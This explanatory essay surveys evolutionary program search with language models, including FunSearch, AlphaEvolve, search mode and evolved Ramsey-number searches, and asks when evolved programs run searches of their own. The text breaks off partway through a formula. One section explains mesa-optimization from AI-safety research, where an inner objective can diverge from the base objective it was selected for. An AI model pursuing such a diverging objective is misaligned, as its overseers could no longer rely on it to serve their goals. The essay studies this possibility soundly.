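# Evolved programs that run their own search or optimization

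## Program search and what it means for a program to search

In program search, a computer looks for a program that produces good solutions to a problem, instead of looking for the solutions directly. Its classical form, genetic programming, is decades old. Once large language models could write code, the edits to the programs no longer had to be random. Google DeepMind built two well-known systems of this kind, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve; AlphaEvolve appeared in May 2025. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) calls such a system an evolutionary coding agent. It has a task with an executable evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that write changes to them, and a procedure that selects which programs feed the next round.

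Evolved programs often run their own searches. If the task is to arrange circles in a square, for example, the winning program may try thousands of arrangements and return the best one, rather than store a fixed arrangement. The outer search, which produces these programs, ranks them by an evaluator score. The inner search runs inside an evolved program and ranks its own candidates by an inner objective, which may differ from the evaluator score.

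### The outer search, step by step

A person writes an initial program and marks the blocks of code that may change. The code outside the marks, called the skeleton, stays fixed and connects the evolved parts to a function that scores them. The initial program has to run, but it can be crude. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) mentions single-line functions that return constants. The scoring function is often simple too. If the goal is to find the largest graph with some property, the function runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

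Novikov and colleagues write the loop itself in six lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

1. A controller draws a parent program from the database, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt out of their code, their scores and some instructions.
3. The language model answers with an edit, usually a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the edit to the parent, which yields a child program.
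5. The evaluator runs the child and gives it a score.
6. The child goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

Selection happens in the first step, since high-scoring programs are more likely to become parents. How much more likely is a setting. In one of the schemes that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, offer, the program with rank $r_i$ (1 for the best) becomes the parent with probability

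$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

With three programs and $\alpha = 1$, the chances of being chosen are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, from the best program to the worst. With $\alpha = 0$ all three are equally likely, and as $\alpha$ grows the best program is chosen nearly every time. The system also lets the model rewrite a whole program or combine two.

Program search with language models has become cheap. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of model outputs, while AlphaEvolve handles hundreds of lines and needs thousands of outputs. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new record packings for a total of $28.

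Scoring programs constrains their results much more tightly than how they produce them. For each of 36 points where a run had found a new best program, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the different programs it wrote typically reached about three quarters of the original's score. A good score is therefore weak evidence of what kind of program earned it, and does not show whether the program searches.

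The language model normally takes part only in the outer search. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused roles for a model: proposing solutions itself, translating a problem for an existing solver, and writing a reusable algorithm. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use the model in the third role. Running the finished algorithm usually requires no further model calls, so any searching it does is ordinary computation.

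### Local search, annealing and gradient descent

Three standard methods turn up again and again inside evolved programs.

Local search starts with a candidate and makes small changes to it. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The search begins with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score improves. This is hill-climbing, and it stops when no small change helps, though the result may be far worse than the best possible graph. Georgiev and colleagues describe FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as the same procedure in a different space, where the candidates are programs that generate graphs and a language model makes the small changes.

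Simulated annealing is local search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so that it can leave a poor local optimum. A number called the temperature controls how often. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the announcement of an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, prints a program that uses this method to search for a low value. A candidate that is worse by an amount $d$ replaces the current one with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 100 and shrinks by one percent per step. At the start, the program accepts 99 percent of candidates that are worse by 1. After about 690 steps, the temperature is near 0.1 and the program accepts fewer than one in 10,000 of them, so by then the method is close to plain hill-climbing.

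Gradient descent applies when the candidate is a list of numbers and the objective changes smoothly with them. It computes how steeply the objective changes with each number, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, and repeats. Gradient ascent steps in the opposite direction to raise the objective. Gradient descent needs far fewer trials than making small random changes, but it can also end in a local optimum, so many programs run it from several starting points or combine it with annealing.

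### Being optimized and optimizing

All three methods are plainly optimization, but it is harder to say in general what makes a system an optimizer. The definition in common use comes from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are.

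"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap to show that something can be optimized without being an optimizer. The cap is good at keeping water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. The optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs and chose this one.

Filan used the bottle cap example in a 2018 post, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, to argue against a rival kind of definition, and he credits Abram Demski with most or all of it. On the rival view, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. The cap passes that test. Because a cap might be excluded as too simple, since "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it fully, Filan also gives the example of his liver, which is complex. Without his liver he would earn no money, and almost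 no change to it would raise his bank balance, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. His later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, argues against the same view with examples of optimizers that fail the test.

Filan wanted a definition that could be checked against source code without running it, and in a later review of his own post he wrote that he knew of none. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition exists, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given neural network qualifies, because its workings are hard to read. Evolved programs largely avoid the second problem because they are code that people can read, but they still leave the problem of definition unsolved.

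Hubinger and colleagues also supply names for the case in which one optimizer produces another. The *base optimizer* searches through algorithms according to a base objective. If the algorithm it finds is itself an optimizer, that algorithm is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses is the *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is supposed to be Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above".) They had neural networks in mind, with gradient descent as the usual base optimizer, but the terms carry over:

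| Term | Counterpart in program search |
|---|---|
| Base optimizer | The outer search |
| Base objective | The evaluator score |
| Learned algorithm | The evolved program |
| Mesa-optimizer | An evolved program that runs an inner search |
| Mesa-objective | The inner objective |

The mesa-optimizer is the whole program. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly reject the reading that it is a smaller agent inside the program. They give the two objectives separate names because the objectives can differ. For example, biological evolution selects for the spread of genes, but it produced human brains, which people use to plan and choose by other standards, sometimes deciding against having children.

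### Three programs that pack circles

Researchers often test these systems on the problem of placing 26 circles, of any sizes, inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Every circle must stay inside the square, and no two may overlap. For circles with radii $r_i$ and $r_j$ whose centres are $d_{ij}$ apart, the second rule means $r_i + r_j \le d_{ij}$.

The evaluator runs a program, checks its output against these rules, and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve reached a total of 2.635. Suppose the archive holds three programs.

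Program A consists of 26 stored centres and radii, and it returns them.

Program B computes a layout by formula. It puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid, which fills the square from edge to edge and gives a sum of the radii of 2.5. Then it fits one small circle into the gap between four neighbours. The centre of that gap lies $0.1\sqrt{2}$ from each of the four centres, so the small circle can have a radius of $0.1(\sqrt{2} - 1)$, or about 0.041, which brings the total to 2.541.

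Program C starts with 26 random centres and finds the radii with the largest sum. Once the centres are fixed, every rule is a linear inequality in the radii, so a standard method called linear programming can find the best sum exactly. The program then moves one centre a little, works out the radii again, and keeps the move if the sum went up. It repeats this 100,000 times and returns the best layout it has seen.

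Only C is an optimizer. While it runs, it searches a space of candidate layouts and compares them by an explicit objective, the sum of radii. B does plenty of arithmetic but never has two layouts to compare. A, like the bottle cap, does no search. Hubinger and colleagues likewise argue that a model that merely stores the right output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer.

None of this would be visible in the scores. If someone ran C for a week and copied its best layout into A, A would produce the same output and get the same score without searching. Even B might beat C if C had an unlucky start.

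Real runs contain all three kinds. In the circle-packing run described in *OpenEvolve*, the first program placed circles in rings by formula and scored about 1.87. By generation 100, the best program was a list of hard-coded coordinates, which scored 2.32. The final program used SLSQP, a gradient-based solver from a standard library, and reached 2.634. *EvoAlloc* (2026) presents a program similar to program C but more elaborate. It builds five starting layouts, improves each by annealing and then by gradient steps, and keeps the best. Its objective is explicit in a line that tests whether `score > best_score`, where the score is the sum of the radii.

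The SLSQP program is a borderline case because its search loop is in the library, not in its own code. But the definition concerns the algorithm that the system runs, and the running program does search, using an objective written in the evolved code, so it seems right to count it. The definition also covers programs that search very little. If program B tried three grid patterns and returned the best, it would qualify. It therefore helps to ask how much a program searches as well as whether it does. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, one for each time the optimizer halves the space of candidates. On that measure, picking the best of three patterns is worth about 1.6 bits, and picking the best of a million random layouts is worth about 20.

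### When the task is itself optimization

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *mesa-optimization* from *meta-optimization*. In meta-optimization, the task is optimization, and somebody builds a system to find a good optimizer, for instance by tuning a gradient descent procedure. In mesa-optimization, the task can be anything, and the search appears inside the solution because it helps. Their wording is not quite consistent. The glossary counts any learned algorithm that is an optimizer as a mesa-optimizer, while the main text says that optimizers found by meta-optimization are not the kind the paper is about. The glossary's broad sense is more useful for evolved programs, because a reader can tell from the code whether a program searches but has to check the prompt, the initial program and the evaluator to tell whether anyone asked it to.

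People often set up these runs specifically to produce a search program. The annealing program in *OpenEvolve* came from a run whose task was to find the minimum of a function of two variables. The initial program was already a random search, so the outer search replaced one optimizer with a better one. AlphaEvolve's search mode, in which every evolved program is a search heuristic with a fixed time budget, is meta-optimization by design, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists "Optimize the optimizer" among the intended uses. Runs like these can show how an evolved search behaves and which objective it follows, but they are not evidence that search arises without being requested, because it was there from the start.

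Circle packing is less clear-cut. It is an optimization problem, but the program only has to return a good packing, and program A does so without searching. Whether an evolved program searches therefore depends largely on the prompt. The prompt in *Helix* (2026) invites the model either to design an explicit constructor or to explore search-based methods. In the *OpenEvolve* run, the developer changed the prompt for the second phase to suggest optimization techniques, and the model then produced the solver. The solver scored higher than programs that do not search, but the run cannot show that the model would have turned to search without the hint.

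The best evidence for mesa-optimization in the narrow sense would come from a run in which the prompt doesn't mention search, the initial program contains none, and programs without it have a fair chance of winning. Even that run would differ from the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues, in which gradient descent would have to build a search algorithm inside a network through small changes to its parameters. A language model has been trained on a great deal of code, including annealing routines, and can add a complete one to a program in a single edit.

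## From evolved scoring functions to evolved search algorithms

FunSearch gave the language model almost no opportunity to add a search routine. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) wrote the loop that builds a solution themselves and let the model rewrite only a short function that the loop calls. Any search in a FunSearch program is therefore mostly human work. With AlphaEvolve, people could let the model write the loop as well, so an AlphaEvolve program may contain a search that the outer search produced.

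### A fixed loop with an evolved priority function

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length $n$, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero in every position modulo 3 (so sums of 3 and 6 count as zero). Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ vectors to choose from.

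The skeleton builds a cap set in a single pass:

1. It lists all the vectors and calls the evolved function, `priority`, once on each to get a number.
2. It adds the vector with the highest number, $v$, to the set.
3. For every vector $c$ that was already in the set, it strikes out $-c - v$ (modulo 3), the one vector that would complete a forbidden triple.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no vectors remain.

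The evaluator score is the size of the finished set.

The initial `priority` function returns 0 for every vector. The loop breaks ties in dictionary order, so it keeps only the vectors that contain no 2s, which number $2^8 = 256$ in eight dimensions. The best evolved function changes only the order in which the loop considers the vectors, and the loop then returns 512 of them, which was a new record. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

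The evolved functions are short. The one that gives a cap set of 1,082 vectors in nine dimensions has nine lines of arithmetic, which compute a weighted total of a few sums over parts of the vector. It scores one vector at a time, and the skeleton compares the scores and repeatedly picks the vector with the highest. This search is limited because the loop never reverses a choice or compares two finished cap sets. If the whole program counts as an optimizer, people wrote its search procedure and the outer search supplied the quantity that the procedure maximizes.

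Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried giving the function access to the vectors already in the set, but this didn't improve the results. A related problem concerns *admissible sets*, collections of vectors from which mathematicians derive bounds on cap sets in high dimensions. For this problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how much the program relied on the loop by counting the vectors that `priority` had ranked above some accepted vector but that the loop had rejected for breaking a rule. They subtracted a millionth of this count from the evaluator score and evolved the program further. The resulting function was longer, but it described the set more closely without the loop and made the set's symmetries easier to spot.

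For the 512-vector cap set, they replaced the greedy loop with a program that picks out the same vectors by fixed rules, without a search, much as program B in the circle-packing example computes its layout by formula. They based the program on the order in which the loop had added the vectors and on the code of the evolved function. The loop had first added 128 vectors without any zeros, then 256 with four nonzero entries, then 128 with five, and the function compared entries in mirrored positions.

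Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, applied the same division of labour to Hash Code, a team programming contest that Google used to run. Its tasks, such as scheduling rides for self-driving cars, have no known efficient exact solution, so teams compete on how good their approximate solutions are. People wrote a greedy program for each task, usually about 200 lines long, and FunSearch evolved the function that scores each possible next step. Some of these programs had to make two kinds of choice, such as which project to start and whom to assign to a role in it. FunSearch evolves only one function, so Veličković and colleagues added a flag to its input indicating which kind of choice to score.

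The greedy programs reached the top percentile in none of the eight qualification rounds held from 2015 to 2022 with their initial scoring functions, but in all eight with evolved ones. In five of those rounds, the evolved versions would have beaten the best human team. Strong human teams often follow the greedy pass with randomized hill-climbing, but Veličković and colleagues added local search by hand on only one test case, so nearly all of the improvement came from better scoring within a fixed pass. They ran the experiment after the contests, and they concede that the language model's training data may have included Hash Code solutions. But the data did not include their greedy programs, and most of the best functions took a chain of 10 to 30 improvements to reach, so simple recall is unlikely.

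AlphaEvolve can work in this way too. To improve the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, Novikov and colleagues evolved a function that ranks machines for an incoming job. If the job would take up a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The score is highest when both shares are small and about equal. Google's scheduler sends the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The evolved part is a formula and does not search. Novikov and colleagues preferred such a formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read the formula and predict what it will do.

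### Four levels of abstraction

The scheduling rule is one of several things AlphaEvolve could have evolved. Novikov and colleagues list four ways to set up the same problem, and the first three correspond to the three circle-packing programs described earlier.

| What evolves | What happens when the result runs | Circle-packing example |
|---|---|---|
| The solution itself, written out as text | No search | Program A, with stored coordinates |
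| A constructor, which builds a solution from scratch | Usually little or no search | Program B, with a formula |
| A search algorithm with a fixed compute budget | Search from a start of its own | Program C, with repeated small moves |
| Solutions and search algorithms together | Search from a particular earlier solution | Program C, started from the best packing so far |

They place FunSearch at the second level, although its skeleton contains a greedy loop.

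Different levels worked better for different problems. Novikov and colleagues suggest that constructors suit problems whose best solutions are highly symmetric, because a short program can describe a symmetric object, and that search algorithms suit problems whose best solutions are less symmetric. They report no test of this hypothesis.

FunSearch's results give some support to the first half of the hypothesis. Three of its five runs on one admissible-set problem found a full-size set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than one percent of full-size sets are. Evolving constructors thus seems to strongly favor symmetric solutions. It also helped on large problems. FunSearch without added hints solved four of five problem sizes, while a standard constraint solver that looked for the vectors directly solved one. For the second half, Georgiev and colleagues describe an inequality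 about functions where AlphaEvolve's gradient-based search produced a step function with 50,000 pieces and no visible pattern. That function seems unlikely to have a short formula. These examples fit the hypothesis, but none compares constructors with evolved search algorithms on the same problems.

The levels can also mix within one study. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible, without any three rows and three columns having ones in all nine cells where they meet. Seven of the evolved programs reached the proven maximum for their grid. Two of them do little more than output a stored grid. Two others build a *circulant* pattern, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The remaining three start from a stored grid and search for improvements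 by removing ones at random and refilling.

One of the circulant programs uses symmetry to make its search space small enough to search thoroughly. Its grid has 11 rows and 22 columns, split into two square blocks. An arbitrary grid of this size can be filled in $2^{242}$ ways. In a circulant block, the first row determines all the others, so there are at most $2^{22}$ possibilities for the whole grid, or about four million. The program tries pairs of first rows, one for each block, and keeps the densest valid pair.

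The programs that improve a stored grid are at the fourth level. One contains a grid with 111 ones, labeled the best known in a code comment, and its search raises the number to 116, the proven maximum. Copying the program's text therefore passes on both an earlier solution and a method for improving it.

### Search mode step by step

Georgiev and colleagues developed search mode after a first attempt failed. They had asked AlphaEvolve to write a function that would improve a bound in analysis. Each call to the language model produced only one function, and these calls were the bottleneck, so they had the evaluator also score thousands of variants of each function, generated by a fixed set of simple transformations. The evaluator was now running a search, but people had written that search and AlphaEvolve could not change it. The results were poor, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute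 partly to this restriction. In search mode, the evolved program runs the search itself.

It works as follows:

1. The system keeps the best construction found so far. At the start this is a simple or random one.
2. The language model writes a new search heuristic, using earlier heuristics and their scores as a guide.
3. The evaluator runs the heuristic on the best construction, with a fixed time limit. Novikov and colleagues give 1,000 seconds as an example, and Georgiev and colleagues give 100.
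4. The heuristic tries as many constructions as it can in that time, working out how good each one is as it goes.
5. The evaluator scores the best construction that the heuristic found, and this becomes the heuristic's own score.
6. If the construction is a new record, later heuristics start from it.

Selection therefore favours programs that can improve an already good solution. The kind of heuristic that works best changes during the run. Broad exploration works well at first because almost any change of direction can help, but small, specialized adjustments work better near the end. The final construction often comes from a chain of different heuristics, each of which continued from where an earlier one had stopped.

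Passing the best construction from one heuristic to the next makes the scores harder to interpret. A heuristic that returned the construction unchanged would match the record, so a high score late in the run comes largely from earlier heuristics. The last heuristic may only be good at refining strong constructions and do badly from a random start. Georgiev and colleagues found the handover especially useful on harder problems, where a single search function may not find a good solution. In those cases, no single program in the archive can replace the whole chain.

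### Why search mode is cheap

The case for search mode rests on the difference in cost between a call to a language model and a trial of one construction. If a program returns a single construction, every construction costs one model call. If it tries $N$ of them, the price of the call is spread over all $N$:

$$\text{cost per construction} = \frac{\text{cost of a model call}}{N} + \text{cost of a trial}.$$

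According to Georgiev and colleagues, one slow model call can set off a search through millions of candidates. Suppose a call takes as much computation as 100,000 trials. Including the call, a program that returns one construction takes 100,001 trials' worth of computation, while a program that tries a million takes an average of 1.1 trials' worth for each.

The saving depends on each trial taking little compute. If each trial means training a neural network, a heuristic gets through very few of them before its time runs out, and the model call may account for only a small part of the total compute. Novikov and colleagues used this approach mainly on mathematical problems where checking a construction is fast. The approach also needs a lot of compute to evaluate each program. FunSearch gave each cap-set program 30 seconds, whereas AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on a single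 program, for example by running the same search from many random starts in parallel.

Running many quick trials is not always better than evolving good constructors. Georgiev and colleagues point out that many of the best mathematical objects can be described by short code, while the many mediocre local optima often cannot. Searching among constructors can therefore skip most of the bad candidates, and may need thousands or even millions of times fewer trials. Search mode gives up this filter to run more trials. It also tends to produce programs that are hard to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the constructions those programs find.

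Georgiev and colleagues used search mode by default when they wanted a good construction and did not need to understand the program. They report that it gave much better results than asking for the construction directly, but they base this judgement on experience with 67 problems and give no side-by-side measurements.

### Generalizer mode

In search mode a program usually has to find one object, such as the best packing of 11 shapes. In what Georgiev and colleagues call *generalizer mode*, the program has to work for any size $n$, and its score is its average performance over a range of sizes. They hope the system will find a pattern in the solutions for small $n$ and turn it into a general rule.

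Georgiev and colleagues tried both modes on a version of the Kakeya needle problem. The task is to slide $n$ thin triangles, each with a different slant, along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by the mathematician Keich in 5 to 10 rounds, and most of its arrangements looked irregular. In generalizer mode, the researchers prompted it to write concise, fast and readable algorithms that avoid black-box optimization. The first programs used evenly spaced positions with small adjustments and did worse than Keich's construction, especially for large $n$. AlphaEvolve made progress after the researchers suggested Keich's construction as a starting point. That construction requires $n$ to be a power of two, and AlphaEvolve then extended it to other values of $n$.

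Search mode does not always do better. For the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the task was to approach the best possible constant, known to be about 1.5675, as closely as possible from below. Search mode reached 1.5080. Generalizer mode quickly reached 1.5 and then stalled, but with hints from an earlier paper it reached about 1.533. The hints make the comparison unequal, but they also show how much a good idea about structure can help compared with more trials.

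In all of these experiments, people decided whether the programs would search. Search mode is designed to produce programs that search, while in generalizer mode, the prompt for the needle problem instructed the model to avoid one kind of search. When AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices, its initial program was already a standard gradient-based optimizer. These runs therefore do not show that search emerges without being prompted. Bhan and colleagues may have seen some unprompted search, since they had to discourage programs that relied too heavily on random search.

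Deciding whether evolved programs may be search algorithms is part of defining the search space, and that definition may matter more than the design of the outer search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate systems with much simpler ones on mathematical bounds. The simple and elaborate systems performed about equally well when given the same search space, and a larger space improved all of them.

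### Later systems

Several systems from 2026 follow the same pattern. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026), AlphaEvolve maintains a population of search algorithms that look for graphs giving new bounds on Ramsey numbers. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) evolves reusable code that can improve any starting solution, including one from a human expert that the language model could not have constructed.

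*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* uses a simpler loop that keeps one champion solver and prompts a language model for a complete replacement in each round. Each new solver gets up to 120 seconds on each of 12 packing problems, and replaces the champion if its total score is higher. The model receives the champion's code, a scoreboard and a list of ideas already tried from earlier rounds, but not the packings themselves, so this is search mode without the handover of constructions.

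The figures fit the argument for search mode, since most model calls cost between one and four dollars and each could start up to 24 minutes of solver time on a home computer. But the language model did not have to invent an optimizer, because the loop started from a strong solver. That solver made many random starts, improved each with a gradient-based method and then computed the best radii by linear programming. It beat all ten of the old records before the language model had written anything. Over the 12 problems, the sum of the radii ended up about 2.6 above the old records, and the initial solver accounts for about 2.0 of that.

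*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) returns to evolved scoring rules but adds search at the stage where the language model writes programs. The model works as an agent that can write and run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. One of the paper's tasks is online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin permanently. As in FunSearch, the evolved program only scores the bins, and a fixed loop puts the item into the highest-scoring bin.

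In one run, the agent carried out ten experiments before its first submission. It generated 400 sequences of items and found that gaps too small for any item made up 58 percent of the wasted space under the usual rule, which picks the bin with the least space left. Next it estimated $U(L)$, the space that a bin with $L$ units free would still have empty at the end. Its new rule scores a bin for an item of size $s$ by the expected reduction in waste,

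$$U(L) - U(L - s),$$

plus a small term to break ties. The agent described $U$ by 13 numbers and tuned them by coordinate descent, a method that adjusts one number at a time to improve the result. On the hidden test sequences, the number of bins above a theoretical minimum fell from 6.55 to 5.39 percent.

When Peng and colleagues disabled the experiments, the average excess rose by 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the language model. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning, because it covers everything the agent did between submissions. In another task, the agent had to recover an equation with an unknown frequency. It tried many frequencies, fitted the rest of the equation for each, and wrote the best value into the program as a constant. In both cases the agent finished the search before submitting the program, and the code contains only the numbers the search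 produced.

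## What the evolved search routines do when they run

The best-documented collection of evolved searches comes from *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, in which Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to write a separate program for each Ramsey number they studied. They describe 33 of these programs, nine of which improved on the best known lower bound. The language model Gemini 3 wrote the descriptions as summaries of the code, and the researchers checked them against it. The summaries leave out many settings, such as most starting temperatures, and often give simple steps grand names. For instance, the step called "Quantum Teleportation" replaces two numbers in a set with their sum and difference.

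### Ramsey numbers

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that connect some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices that are all connected to one another, and an independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The Ramsey number $R(r,s)$ is the smallest $n$ for which every graph on $n$ vertices contains a clique of size $r$ or an independent set of size $s$. For example, $R(3,3) = 6$ means that any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, and that six is the smallest number for which this is true. It can fail for five people, for instance if they sit in a circle and each knows only the two people beside them.

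Mathematicians know few Ramsey numbers exactly, but a single graph on $n$ vertices with no clique of size $r$ and no independent set of size $s$ proves that $R(r,s)$ is at least $n+1$. To raise the bound for $R(3,13)$ from 60 to 61, AlphaEvolve's program had to find a graph on 60 vertices with no triangle and no independent set of size 13. A 60-vertex graph has 1,770 pairs of vertices, each with or without an edge, and about five trillion groups of 13 vertices that might be independent. Five of the nine new bounds are one higher than the old ones. The largest gain was for $R(4,19)$, from 213 to 219.

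### The program for R(3,13)

The program builds its graph one vertex at a time:

1. It starts with a cyclic graph. It places the vertices around a circle, picks a set of distances, and connects two vertices if the distance between them is in the set. The circle of five people is a cyclic graph with distance 1. The program looks for the largest valid graph of this kind. This is a small search space, since a circle of 60 vertices has only 30 distances and therefore about a billion cyclic graphs.
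2. It adds a vertex and proposes several sets of neighbours for it. The new vertex needs an edge to every independent set of size 12, or it would extend that set to 13. But no two of its neighbours may share an edge, because the three would form a triangle. Some proposals aim at the first condition, some use a large independent set as the neighbours, and some are random.
3. It gives each proposal a short annealing run with fast cooling and keeps the graph that ends with the lowest energy.
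4. It anneals that graph at full length.
5. If the energy reaches zero, the graph is valid, and the program goes back to step 2 to add another vertex.

The energy is a weighted count of violations,

$$E = \lambda_1 \times (\text{triangles}) + \lambda_2 \times (\text{independent sets of size 13}),$$

whereas the evaluator score depends mainly on how many vertices the finished graph has. The program changes the weights as it runs. If triangles make up most of the violations, it raises $\lambda_1$, so that removing a triangle lowers the energy by more.

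The trial runs in step 3 save time because a full annealing run takes a long time and many sets of neighbours won't lead to a good solution. However, the program can also discard a good proposal that improves slowly, since it evaluates each one by its energy after a short run.

### The acceptance rule in numbers

The annealing rule accepts a change that raises the energy by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$ at temperature $T$. If changing one edge in one of these graphs creates two more violations, each with a weight of 1, then $\Delta E = 2$. At $T = 1$ the program accepts the change with probability $e^{-2}$, or about one time in seven. At $T = 0.2$ the probability is $e^{-10}$, or about one time in 22,000. The program for $R(3,6)$ multiplies the temperature by 0.9999 at each cooling step, so it takes about 16,000 steps to cool from 1 to 0.2.

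The chance of accepting a harmful change depends only on the ratio of $\Delta E$ to $T$, so raising the weight of one kind of violation is equivalent to lowering the temperature for that kind alone. If the weight of a triangle doubles from 1 to 2, $\Delta E$ for a change that creates two triangles rises from 2 to 4, and the chance of accepting it at $T = 1$ falls from 0.135 to 0.018. The $R(3,6)$ program gives triangles a weight of 100. At $T = 1$, it would accept a change whose only effect is to add a triangle with a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so such changes are effectively banned.

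An evolved program's annealing loop can contribute little or nothing to its result. The program for $R(4,4)$ first builds a known valid graph on 17 vertices from a formula. It then anneals random graphs on 18 or more vertices, resetting the temperature to 1 whenever it falls below a minimum. But $R(4,4)$ is exactly 18, so no valid graph that large exists. At best, the annealing adds a small bonus to the score, because the evaluator also gives credit for a second, larger graph with few violations.

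For $R(3,3)$ and $R(3,4)$, AlphaEvolve's programs did not search at all. They contained graphs that the language model had memorized.

### Filters, tabu lists and kicks

The program for $R(4,13)$ works on larger graphs, so each check takes more computation. It starts from a graph on 127 vertices that connects two vertices if their difference is a cube modulo 127, and it has to reach 138 vertices. A graph of that size has about $6 \times 10^{17}$ groups of 13 vertices, so the program keeps a list of all current violations and updates only the affected entries after each change.

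It also ranks possible changes by quick estimates of risk and does exact counts only for the best ones. For example, it counts the vertices adjacent to both ends of an edge, because a clique of size four containing that edge must also contain two of those vertices. When it adds a vertex, it copies the edges of an existing vertex and flips 5 to 15 percent of them, assuming that a pattern that works for one vertex will nearly work for another.

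The program for $R(3,18)$ filters whole graphs. A fast heuristic looks for an independent set of size 18, and if it finds one, the program drops the graph as invalid. If it finds none, an exact solver still has to check the graph, because the heuristic may have missed one.

The $R(4,13)$ program uses tabu search to leave local optima. In its standard form, this method always makes the best available change, even if that change makes the graph worse, and keeps a list of recent changes that it may not reverse yet. Without the list, the search would leave a local optimum in one step and return in the next. In the $R(4,6)$ program, a change stays on the list for about as many iterations as the graph has vertices.

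Tabu search can still get stuck in a larger region of poor graphs. If the $R(4,13)$ program makes no progress for 500 iterations, it flips a short series of random edges regardless of the effect on the energy, which Nagda and colleagues call a strategic kick. The $R(4,7)$ program waits 100 iterations and then flips 10 percent of the edges.

Cremer (2026), in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, describes a case that shows why such kicks help. An AI coding agent wrote his search code under his guidance, without an evolutionary loop, but the code has many of the same parts as the evolved routines. One search had reduced a graph on 344 vertices to a single violation and stalled. A random change to four edges raised the count to 140, and further search brought it down to zero, which proved that $R(8,10)$ is at least 345. The annealing rule in his basic repair routine would accept a single step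 that raised the energy by 139 with a probability of only about $10^{-22}$, even at the routine's highest temperature.

The program for $R(4,15)$ adds a memory of how often each edge, and each distance around the circle, has appeared in valid graphs. It uses these counts to propose edges for larger graphs and to choose which edge to remove from a clique. An edge's score for removal rises with the number of cliques this would break, and falls if removal might create large independent sets or if the edge has often appeared in valid graphs. When the search stalls, the program flips every edge at the distance that occurs most often in the remaining cliques. The memory carries information from one graph to the next, which neither annealing nor a tabu list does for long. It could also bias the search towards graphs like the early ones, and Nagda and colleagues do not report results without it.

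The program for $R(4,14)$ set its record without these devices. It considers only cyclic graphs and groups the possible distances into families. If there are 14 families or fewer, it tries every combination, at most 16,384 of them; otherwise it samples combinations at random. Checking each graph is quick because every vertex of a cyclic graph has the same surroundings. If the graph contains a clique of size four, it contains one that includes vertex 0, so the program only has to look for triangles among that vertex's neighbours.

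### Tuning and choice of strategy during the run

Many of the programs also change how they search as they run. It helps to separate three levels:

| What changes | What guides the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate graph | The energy | The $R(3,13)$ program flips edges to remove violations |
| The settings of the search | Recent progress or past successes | The $R(3,11)$ program raises the temperature when it stalls |
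| The strategy | The results of trials | The $R(4,17)$ program compares several ways of grouping distances |

Cremer's code gives an exact rule for the second level. Its temperature is

$$T = 0.25 + \min(2.5,\ t/100),$$

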